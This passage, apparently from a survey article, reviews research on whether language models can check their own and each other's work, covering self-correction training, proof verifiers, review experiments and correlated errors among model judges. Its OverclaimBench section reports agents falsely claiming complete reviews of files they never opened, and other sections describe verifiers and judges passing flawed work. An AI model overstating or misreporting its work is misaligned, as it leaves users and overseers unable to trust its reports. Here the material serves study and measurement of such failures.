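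The skill carried over to new problems: after training on one set of short programming tasks, the model gained 12.2 points between its first and second attempts on another, HumanEval. Training the model to imitate recorded corrections worked nearly as well for repairing a fixed set of faulty programs, but made it worse at revising its own. This supports SCoRe's premise that a model should practise on its own mistakes.

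SCoRe still needs an outside signal, but only during training, where the reward depends on known solutions. Users then need no oracle labels, but the developer needs many problems with answers that a program can check. The self-correction that the model learns may not transfer to tasks without such answers.

### Training a prover with a proof verifier

A mathematical proof has no final answer that a program can compare with a known one, and even when a problem does have a final answer, faulty reasoning can produce the correct one. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), from DeepSeek, addresses this by training a verifier to judge proofs and using its verdicts to train a prover, the model that writes the proofs.

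Human experts first score a collection of proofs. The verifier learns to list the problems in a proof and to give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and earns a reward when its score matches the experts'. But a verifier can give a bad proof the right low score while citing errors that do not exist. A model therefore checks whether the cited problems are real and justify the score, a step called meta-verification, and the result becomes part of the verifier's reward.

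The prover must then write a proof and review it. Its reward depends on the quality of the proof and the accuracy of the review, so it gets a higher reward for reporting a flaw than for calling the same flawed proof correct. Without this incentive, the prover tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws in them.

As the prover improves, its errors become harder to find, so the system runs the verifier many times on each new proof, checks the reported problems, and uses the combined verdicts as new training labels in place of human scores. With many attempts and rounds of checking per problem, the resulting model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition.

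With automatic labels, an error that the verifier misses every time enters the training data as a correct step. Song and colleagues found another limit in a simpler procedure that repeatedly trained a model on the answers it had accepted. The generation-verification gap shrank to zero within a few rounds, regardless of model size, and the answers became less varied. *DeepSeekMath-V2* avoids relying on a fixed gap by improving the verifier as well as the prover, and by using more computation for checking as the proofs get harder.

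### An ability that models use unevenly

If training mainly teaches models to use an ability they already have, that ability should appear under the right conditions even without such training. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. The errors ranged from trivial ones, such as a statement that 1 + 1 is 3, to faulty steps in competition maths.

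Tsui defines the blind spot as one minus the ratio of the two success rates. If a model reaches the right answer in 80% of cases when the error is the user's but only 20% when the error is its own, its blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. Qwen3-14B, which can run with or without extended reasoning, recovered from 11.7% of the errors in its own text with reasoning off and 84.3% with it on. Adding "Wait" with reasoning off raised the recovery rate to 86.8%. The model had the knowledge to correct these errors but mostly used it only when extended reasoning was on or "Wait" was added.

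Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Typical collections of example answers for training assistants contain almost no words that mark a change of mind, such as "Wait" or "However", because people prefer polished answers. In two collections written by reasoning models, the median example contained 30 and 170 such words respectively. Training Llama 3.1 8B on just 5,306 such examples reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Nearly all the examples were about subjects other than maths, while the tests were mostly maths, so the model had probably learned a general habit rather than new mathematics.

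These numbers overstate how much adding "Wait" would help in practice. Every reply in the test contained an error, so adding it could hardly do harm. In real use, someone would have to add it to correct answers too, and the 2023 experiments showed that a hint of doubt can easily make a model abandon those.

The inserted errors may also have been unusually easy to spot. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The models could have caught those caught errors in their own work but did not. For the other 90% or so, the models may have lacked the necessary knowledge, or may have failed to use it whether the error appeared as their own or as the user's.

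Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can recover from an error partway through a solution in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. A model wrote the first 100 tokens (word fragments) of its solution, another model inserted an error, such as a shifted decimal point or a division in place of a multiplication, and the first model continued from there. The researchers repeated the test with an opening written by a different model.

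| Accuracy on GSM8K (%) | No inserted error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |

The small models solved almost as many problems as the large ones when nothing went wrong, but rarely recovered from an error. Both size and training seem to matter. The two 70-billion-parameter models often recovered without any special training as reasoning models, while QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, which had such training, did better when continuing their own openings. When continuing another model's text, QwQ did worse than either of the 70-billion-parameter models. Silver and colleagues suggest that training had tied QwQ's checking to a familiar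 style of writing. DeepSeek-R1 resumed checking regardless of which model had written the opening.

### Self-verification as a confidence score

A model's verdict can be useful even if the model cannot fix the error, because a system can withhold doubtful answers or pass them to a person. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested this on five small models with multiple-choice questions. Each model chose an answer, then was asked whether that answer was correct. The probability it gave to the word "True" served as its confidence.

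Phalod measured AUROC, which is how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For comparison, Phalod also scored each answer by the probability the model assigned to it when writing it, averaged over the answer's length, which doesn't require asking the model a second question.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, self-verification raised the AUROC of Qwen-7B from 0.555 to 0.886. It also helped Qwen-1.5B and Phi-2, but not DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, which is slightly larger than Qwen-7B and has had reasoning training. So size and reasoning training alone do not determine how well a model judges itself. The test may have put the DeepSeek model at a disadvantage, because the model had to give its verdict in the next word, with no room to reason first.

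The results were much worse on TruthfulQA, whose questions target popular misconceptions. Qwen-7B improved only from 0.593 to 0.667, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B fell from 0.614 to 0.494. TinyLlama fell from 0.562 to 0.363, so it was usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Whether self-verification helped or hurt Qwen-1.5B depended on the wording of the question. A model that has learned a misconception tends to both state and confirm it, so its confidence is least informative for errors that many people share.

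A second simple baseline, the answer's total probability without averaging over its length, often did better than self-verification on TruthfulQA. A developer should therefore test whether the extra verification question adds anything to the probabilities the model has already calculated.

### The errors and guesses that remain

As models improve, the errors they still make may be harder for them to correct. Li calls this the accuracy-correction paradox. In the experiment on harder GSM8K problems, GPT-3.5 solved 66% and corrected 27% of its errors, while DeepSeek-Chat solved 94% and corrected 17%. Li suggests that a larger share of stronger models' errors are deep, such as misreading the problem, rather than shallow, such as slips in arithmetic. Calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes and 22% of DeepSeek-Chat's.

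The evidence for the paradox is thin. DeepSeek-Chat's measured correction rate rests on only 30 errors, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 35%, a range that includes GPT-3.5's rate. The models also classified their own errors, which they may do badly. SCoRe is a counterexample of sorts, since its training raised both first-attempt accuracy and the share of remaining errors that the model corrected. The paradox may describe models trained in self-correction less well than models without that training.

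Current coding agents are still poor at judging whether code is correct. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Gupta (2026) gave ten agents chains of 20 requests in which each request built on the last. The agents completed 95% of requests presented one at a time but only 51% of those in chains, largely because they accepted work that had passed their own tests and then built on its hidden mistakes. When asked whether an implementation was correct, they did barely better than chance, answering correctly 53% of the time.

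A model that is unsure about a factual question can decline to answer. But a model that gives a wrong answer may also have had doubts and guessed anyway, as students do in an exam that gives no marks for a blank.

Training can reduce guessing with fairly small drawbacks. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer a question, answer a related question that probes the same fact, then answer the original question again. If the first and last answers conflict, the model declines to answer. The researchers did not train the models to reproduce the false answers in these examples, so that they would learn to check without learning the falsehoods.

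In one test on trivia questions, this cut Gemma 2 9B's wrong answers from 22.0% to 9.7% of all questions, while right answers fell from 77.0% to 74.3%. Simply training the model to refuse questions it had previously got wrong reduced wrong answers further, to 6.9%, but right answers fell to 64.3%. In both cases, the model made fewer errors because it had learned when to decline to answer.

### Judging an answer and reporting on work

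At the end of a long task, an agent says whether its result is right and what it did to get there. Judging the result can be difficult, but reporting the work should be easy because the record of files opened and commands run is already in the agent's context. If an agent claims to have read a file it never opened, the difficulty of judging results doesn't explain the error.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) presents OverclaimBench, a set of tests that compares agents' reports with that record. Twelve models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reviewed collections of files in five scenarios, such as a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. Each collection fit in the model's context. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file.

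In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one assigned file unopened. It explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those incomplete runs and did not mention the gap in another 27.5%, so about four in five were misleading. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for one version of GPT-5.6, and more capable models within a family were no more honest about incomplete work. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents led them to open more files, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

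The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that reported an incomplete review missed 76.8%, but their users at least knew to look further.

Smyth and colleagues chose demanding tasks because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates do not apply to all agent work. Selena Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found severe misrepresentation of success in only about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. She counted only severe cases, across all kinds of work, while OverclaimBench counts any undisclosed gap in long reviews. Milder cases also create extra work for users. Dongmei Zhang (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied conversations in which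 agents admitted to a false report, most commonly one that overstated success. Users needed an average of 4.3 further messages to sort out the problem.

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards the appearance of finished work. If a grader sees only the final report, a confident claim of completeness may score higher than an honest admission that the work is unfinished, which is the opposite of the incentive in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They did not test this explanation, but OpenAI has blamed similar graders for false claims by its earlier model o3. The company added impossible tasks to its training and rewarded honest admissions of failure to reduce such claims. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that work, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. Users can catch this kind of false report without waiting for better training, by using a short program to compare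 the list of assigned files with the log of files the agent opened.

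## The view that a second model can do the checking

Even a model that has learned to check its own work well uses the same weights to check the work as it used to produce it. If it confuses the median with the mean, it may therefore approve its own mistake. Supporters of cross-model verification would have a different model review the work, because that model may not share the confusion.

The argument from lack of new information doesn't rule out checking by a second model, because that model's weights are a separate source of information about the world. How much they add depends on how much the two models' training overlaps. Many reviewer models in use today are closely related to the model whose work they check. OpenAI, for example, trains its automated code reviewer as a separate task within the training of its coding agent, Codex. The reviewer comments on 36% of the proposed code changes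 that Codex wrote entirely on its own.

### Preference for one's own answers

A second model may also be more impartial. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models recognise and favour their own writing, a tendency known as self-preference bias. One plausible cause is that a model writes what it already rates as probable.

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, rather than because it is biased. A fairer test of bias uses only wrong answers and checks whether a model accepts more of its own than of other models'. Even that test can't fully separate bias from ignorance, because a model's own errors come from the problems it finds hardest. Either way, the model misses errors that the user wants caught.

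Lu and colleagues ran this kind of test on a large scale. Their 37 open models ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the nine sets of problems covered school and competition maths, Sudoku, logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, everyday knowledge, and academic subjects. A verifier read a problem and a proposed answer, reasoned in writing, and called the answer correct or incorrect. The researchers compared three settings:

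- In self-verification, a model judged its own answers.
- In same-family verification, it judged answers from its relatives, as when a large Llama 3 model judged a small one.
- In cross-family verification, it judged answers from other families. A model before and after its training as an assistant counted as two families, because the two versions behave so differently.

Verifier gain is the accuracy of the answers a verifier accepts minus the overall accuracy of the model that wrote them. It was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from a different model family. Models that solved more problems were no better at improving their own results through self-verification. They accepted more of the wrong answers written by themselves or by other models in their family, but slightly fewer of those from other families.

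Lu and colleagues then measured how similar the models' solutions were by converting the solutions of 12 models into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and comparing these for each pair of models. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more of one model's wrong answers the other accepted when verifying them. Verifier gain fell as similarity rose across families, but the gains within families were too small to show a clear trend.

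Similarity may not be the whole cause. Two accurate models write similar solutions partly because both are right, and an accurate model leaves little for a verifier to improve. The errors a strong model still makes may also be harder for any verifier to find.

The comparison between settings also has the same weakness as Reitich's arithmetic experiment, because a strong model can show a large gain by filtering a weak model's answers even if it would have done better answering the questions alone. The results are therefore better evidence that models judge their own answers poorly than that two models together do better than the stronger one alone.

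### Models that have already checked

Training models to reason before answering widened the difference between judging their own work and judging another model's. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after such training. The trained models solved more problems and rejected fewer of their own right answers, but they accepted more of their own wrong ones and gained less from self-verification. They improved other model families' results more when used as verifiers, especially the Qwen3 models.

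One explanation is that these models already check their work while answering. Lu and colleagues searched the answers for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A separate self-check would then mostly repeat one the model had already made. This may also explain why *Mind the Gap* found that larger models gained more from filtering their own answers, since it tested older models that had not had this training.

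On this account, a reasoning model may gain little from self-verification because it has already caught its easy errors before answering and cannot detect the rest. A small gain is therefore not evidence of careless reasoning. However, the phrase count measures only how often the models appeared to check, not how often checking found an error.

Verification also gave larger gains on maths, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on everyday knowledge and academic subjects. Maths problems and puzzles like these tend to be easier to check than to solve. On factual questions, a second model helps mainly when it has knowledge that the first model lacks.

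### Two reviews of the same work

Lu and colleagues' verifiers gave a single verdict on each short answer. Reviewers of longer work must find specific defects, and a user who wants two reviews must decide whether to get the second from the same model or a different one. Song (2026) tested this choice in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, using 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6: ten Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Each contained five planted errors, such as a false statement, an inconsistency or a missing function.

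The reviewers were Claude itself, GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. The ten conditions differed in the reviewer and in what it could see, and each had 90 review sessions. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the 150 planted errors. The table covers the eight conditions in which the reviewer had not seen the conversation that produced the work.

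| Reviewer | Errors found, work only (%) | Errors found, work and request (%) | Findings that matched a planted error, work only (%) | Findings that matched a planted error, work and request (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8 | 38.4 | 27.5 | 28.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3 | 24.9 | 29.2 | 30.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9 | 20.0 | 34.2 | 35.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27.1 | 21.8 | 31.5 | 27.4 |

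Every review found fewer than half of the errors. GPT-5.4 found the most. It also scored higher than a fresh session of Claude on F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that matched an error, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no higher than Claude, so a different but weaker reviewer brought no advantage.

Pairs of reviews gave a clearer result. In the first run, a fresh session of Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, and 35 errors appeared in both reviews. Together they found 85 of the 150 errors, or 56.7%. Two fresh sessions of Claude together found 64, or 42.7%. The difference of 14 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 6.7 to 22.

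This does not show that the difference between the models helped, because GPT-5.4 may simply be the better reviewer. Of the 145 errors for which both sessions succeeded, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, a gap small enough that it could be chance. The two models also tended to miss the same errors. If their misses had been unrelated, the mixed pair would have found about 96 of the 150 errors instead of 85.

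The better reviewer may depend on the material. On tutorials, every condition with a different model scored above every condition with Claude, but on code, Claude in a fresh session scored highest, mainly because fewer of its findings were unfounded. Song did not test these differences for significance.

A reviewer with different training also makes its own mistakes. Song attributed 187 of the 1,995 unmatched findings from the other models to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. Of these, 136 were claims that some feature or tool did not exist, apparently because the reviewer's training data did not include it. Song sorted the findings by keyword and did not check the result by hand, so the counts are rough.

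### Problems with the review data

Song is unusually open about the weaknesses of this experiment, and there are many:

- One model wrote all the work, and a single model represented each level of reviewer ability. The reviewers also ran in different software with different built-in instructions.
- The records of Claude's reviews contain no raw output. Song excluded one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files, and also excluded 14 failed calls to the other models.
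- The matching program could credit a finding that merely pointed to the right line. It counted a real but unplanted defect as a false alarm, so the reviewers were probably more precise than the table suggests.
- The program compared keywords with a Korean answer key, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English. It may therefore have undercounted Claude's findings.
- GPT-5.4 ran in an agent that could read files in its working folder, and nobody recorded which folder that was. None of its findings mentions the answer key, but Song could not rule out access.

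The headline figures also come from favourable runs. Claude's three fresh-session runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. Mixed pairs still found more errors, but results varied considerably depending on which runs were paired.

A deeper limitation is that the errors were planted. According to the run logs, Claude inserted them on instruction, in separate sessions. The main argument for a second model is that it need not share the misconception behind the author's error, but no misconception produced these errors. The experiment therefore measures how well models notice defects, and provides little evidence on whether a second model avoids the author's misconceptions. Lu and colleagues' results are better evidence on that point because the errors being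 checked were genuine mistakes.

### Finding nearly every known error

The best reviewers have improved very quickly at checking another kind of document, the research paper. Since January 2026, economists at the University of Zurich have had AI systems write 1,000 papers evaluating public policies, far more than people could check by hand. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) introduces a classification of research errors called CRED and a benchmark based on it to test whether models can check these papers.

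Recall is the share of the benchmark's errors that a verifier finds. It was about 30% for the first reasoning models, eighteen months before the newest results. By February 2026, the best models found five in six errors, and in July, Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest cost of finding half of the errors fell by a factor of about 90 within a year.

The 99% applies to papers with a single error. Recall fell when a paper contained several, as a carelessly written paper would. The verifiers' stated confidence was also too unreliable to use for deciding which papers a person could safely skip. The benchmark can score only the kinds of error in its classification.

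Recall doesn't measure how many false alarms a verifier raises. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers contain a severe error. A verifier with 99% recall flags 99 of them, but if it also flags a tenth of the 900 sound papers, 90 of its 189 flags are wrong. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott used an expert adjudicator to measure precision, the share of reported errors that are real, but they measured it on Codex 5.5, the leading model when they made the selection. The 99% recall of Codex 5.6 Sol therefore has no matching precision figure, and a model that reports more problems can have higher recall but lower precision.

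*AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes a report in The Economist that an AI verifier found errors in all 1,000 AI-written papers, and at least one severe error in 842 of them. The magazine also had Refine, a verification company, check 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals. Refine's models and a human reviewer flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error. The AI-written papers are probably much worse, but the two exercises used different methods. In Refine's, a person checked for serious errors, which may have removed some false alarms.

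*Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports precision and recall for the same model, Claude Opus 5.5, which judged whether numbers in papers by AI research agents could be traced to the evidence behind them. It approved 97% of the traceable numbers, but 11 of the 102 numbers it approved were not traceable. When a rule-based checker also had to approve, only 1 of the 52 approved numbers was not traceable, but the pair approved only 54% of the traceable numbers.

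A model can also catch defects that fixed checks miss. In *VeriLoop* (2026), fixed checks blocked five of seven defective research projects, and adding a model as auditor raised this to all seven without blocking any of the nine sound ones. Seven defective projects are too few to estimate a rate, but the example shows why a developer might use both.

### How strong the reviewer must be

If checking is easier than solving, a cheap model might be able to review an expensive model's work. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on model-written proofs for olympiad problems, which human experts had graded. It compared two leading commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with four smaller open models from the GPT-OSS and Qwen3.5 families.

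The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs that a model accepts and the share of flawed proofs that it rejects. A model that accepted every proof would score 50%. Scores ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, the second-smallest model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models also gave inconsistent verdicts more often when they judged the same proof three times.

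The small models' main problem was accepting flawed proofs, which they did on average 13.3 percentage points more often than the commercial models. The two groups' average rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. In the false acceptances, Naik and colleagues commonly found that the verifier had repeated the flawed reasoning and endorsed it, or had supplied a missing argument itself and then accepted the proof as if the author had included it.

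These rates depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. Strict instructions to grade every step made models reject many correct proofs and sharply lowered even GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy. Naik and colleagues then used a coding agent to search for prompts that expose particular kinds of error. One prompt told the verifier to repair the proof and reject it if the repair required real changes, so the verifier's tendency to fill gaps helped it find them. For nearly all of 140 flawed proofs, at least one of 12 such prompts led GPT-OSS-120B to identify the error.

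That ability came with false rejections, as individual prompts rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. Rejecting a proof whenever any prompt objected would reject even more correct ones. If each of 12 prompts independently rejected 10% of correct proofs, this rule would reject 72% of them.

Naik and colleagues therefore used a vote. The verifier judged each proof 12 times, using eight different prompts, and accepted it if at least eight verdicts were favourable. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, above that of the commercial models, and reduced both false acceptances and false alarms. The small models could evidently find many of the errors they had missed, but a single general prompt was not enough to make them do so. Using a small model saves less than it appears to, because each proof takes 12 calls and the prompt search relied on stronger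 models and graded proofs.

The result does not seem to extend to every kind of checking. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested models on 2,526 bibliography entries, some of them invented or altered in one of 14 ways. Neither smaller models nor better prompts matched the leading models. Models that could look references up caught more fakes but also raised more false alarms. Clever prompting may have helped with proofs but not citations because a proof contains most of what a reader needs to check it, while a citation can look normal and refer to nothing.

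Work may still be wrong even when a strong reviewer finds no fault in it. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) makes this point, drawing on an economic theorist's experience of using Codex to look for errors in draft results. Codex raised false alarms, including objections to notation and demands for needless generality, which a person had to sort out. The author considered missed errors more dangerous, since a false lemma would go unnoticed if both the writing model and the reviewing model accepted it.

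### What the reviewer should see

A reviewer could see only the finished work, or also the request, the record of what the author did, and the author's explanation. Each addition can make errors easier or harder for the reviewer to find.

The explanation carries the most obvious risk, because it may contain a persuasive version of the very mistake that the reviewer should find. Models can go wrong by following another model's reasoning, as Llama 3.2 did with Mistral's solutions in Reitich's experiment. The small verifiers that repeated a proof's flawed steps and endorsed them failed in a similar way. The reasoning can't be withheld when it is the work under review, as in a proof, but a reviewer can judge code without first reading why its author thinks it is correct.

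Song's experiment is weak evidence on this question. When Claude reviewed its work in a fresh session, without the conversation that had produced it, its F1 score was 28.6%, compared with 27.1% in the original session. The difference was not significant, and the fresh session also lacked the user's request. A second review in the original session lowered the score to 21.7%. Even in a fresh session, the same model reviews the work with the same knowledge and preferences.

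All four reviewers in Song's table found somewhat more planted errors when they were not shown the request. Song suggests that a reviewer with a list of requirements checks the work against the list and overlooks other faults. This is a hypothesis, and the differences are small and untested. A reviewer without the request also cannot tell that a program lacks a required feature. Where resources allow, one review with the request and another without it would cover both kinds of fault.

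Giving a reviewing model more information may also do little to help it find errors. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) examined simulated airline and shop assistants that could change customers' records. In 11 cases, an assistant made a change it should not have made. A model acting as judge passed 10 or all 11 of these, whether or not it saw the company's policy or the transcript. It gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when asked again, so its consistency was not evidence of accuracy. A stronger judge still passed six. A simple program that compared the expected changes with the actual ones caught all 11.

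Im also found that checks meant to stop bad changes rejected valid requests, probably because they worked from a summary of the evidence that omitted the order's status and the fact that the customer had proved their identity. A reviewer that doesn't read the author's arguments still needs the facts on which the decision depends, preferably from the original records.

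## Whether different models make different mistakes

When a second model approves an answer, or reaches the same answer separately, its agreement is evidence that the answer is right only if the two models tend to make different mistakes. Suppose two models each get 10% of a set of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of the questions and both are wrong on 1%, so they are right 98.8% of the time when they agree. If they err on exactly the same questions, they always agree and are right 90% of the time, the same as one model alone.

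Different models' errors overlap only partly, but far more than they would if the errors were independent. Researchers disagree about how many errors this leaves for a second model to catch.

### Measuring shared errors

The share of questions on which two models agree mostly reflects how accurate they are. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Error consistency, a measure from research on image recognition, removes this effect. If c_obs is the observed share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share that their accuracies alone would produce, then

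error consistency = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

If the two models were both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, the score would be 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The score is 0 when their errors are independent and 1 when they are always right and wrong on the same questions.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure for language models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their version, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, because a user comparing them would notice that something was wrong. It also uses the probability each model gives to each option, so a narrow preference counts for less than a confident one.

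Other researchers record each answer as right or wrong and correlate these results between models. Some instead report a latent correlation, which assumes that a continuous score lies behind each right-or-wrong result and gives higher numbers. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calculated both for the same maths answers from 67 models, and the averages were 0.53 for the ordinary correlation and 0.78 for the latent one. Correlations from different papers are therefore comparable only if the researchers calculated them in the same way.

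### How alike current models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares multiple-choice answers from 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and from 349 models on another leaderboard. When two models on Helm both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Choosing randomly among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the other leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

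Kim and colleagues found that models agreed on more of their errors when they came from the same company or shared an underlying design. Even after accounting for these two factors, they found that the more accurate two models were, the more often they chose the same wrong option. Goel and colleagues found a similar trend in more than 100 open-weight models, whose mistakes became more like those of other developers' models as capabilities rose.

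This trend may have mundane causes. Accurate models make fewer easy errors, so a larger share of their errors may come from questions with one very tempting wrong option. Mistakes in the answer key would also make accurate models appear to share errors, because they would all give the right answer and be marked wrong. Shared errors on tempting options can mislead a user who relies on agreement between models, but mistakes in the answer key make the problem look worse than it is.

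Similarity also affects how models judge each other's work. In a study by Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Lu and colleagues similarly found that verifiers accept more wrong answers from models whose solutions resemble their own.

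### Accuracy and independence

A more independent checker is not always a better one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. If the models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and the correlation between these errors is ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

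Suppose the first model accepts 10% of false claims. If a checker accepts 5% and its errors have a correlation of 0.36 with the first model's, both models accept 2.9% of false claims. A checker from another family might have a correlation of only 0.26, but if it accepts 15% of false claims, both models accept 4.3%.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models and saw little benefit from pairing models from different families. In one version of their test, this lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another version, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The researchers read the verdicts from the models' internal activity in both versions, so the figures may differ for written verdicts.

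### How much a panel adds

If a checker makes too many of the same errors as the model whose work it checks, a developer might add more checkers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to say whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391.

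A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes. If k judges have errors with the same variance σ², and each pair has correlation φ, the variance of their average error is σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. For n independent judges it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For Kohli's panel, n is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. As k grows, n approaches 1/φ, which is about 2.6 here, so a panel of similar judges would be worth less than three independent ones, however many were added.

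Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates as the real ones would reach about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The real panel reached 72.0%, and its best member alone reached 71.8%. On two similar sets of questions, the panel scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below the best member. All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 of the original 1,000 items, and 29 of those verdicts (9.1%) were wrong.

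Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings, since people often disagree about such sentences. But Kohli found that human disagreement explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, even with access to the correct answers.

Repeated votes from one model add even less when its errors are consistent. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, had 28 models approve or reject claims, programs and solutions. Samples from the same model typically had a latent correlation of almost 1, compared with about 0.6 for open-weight models from different families. In their mathematical model, the error rate of a majority vote among an unlimited number of judges is

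Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

where p is each judge's accuracy, ρ the latent correlation, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. For judges with 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.6, this is 13.9%. An infinite panel would therefore remove only about 30% of the errors that one judge makes.

Self-consistency did much better on GSM8K because many errors there were slips that varied from sample to sample. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) describes a case where voting over repeated samples instead reinforced a mistake that GPT-OSS 20B usually made. When the model checked altered maths solutions, voting cut its score on one of the questions from 76.3% to 32.0%.

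### Why the best model can beat the majority

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of them, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

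Manrique and colleagues blame shared errors for the majority's poor result, but unequal ability probably contributed too, since each model had one vote and their accuracies ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. If 15 models guessed independently, at least one would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵), so the 98.4% is weak evidence for the researchers' interpretation that the models collectively know the answers.

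Chen studied the questions that every model gets wrong. If these make up a share β of all questions, no vote or other method of choosing among the models' answers can be right on more than a share 1 − β.

| Task | Models | Questions | Best model (%) | At least one right (%) | All wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (MATH-500) | 67 | 330 | 83.6 | 94.8 | 5.2 |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 82.5 | 92.1 | 7.9 |
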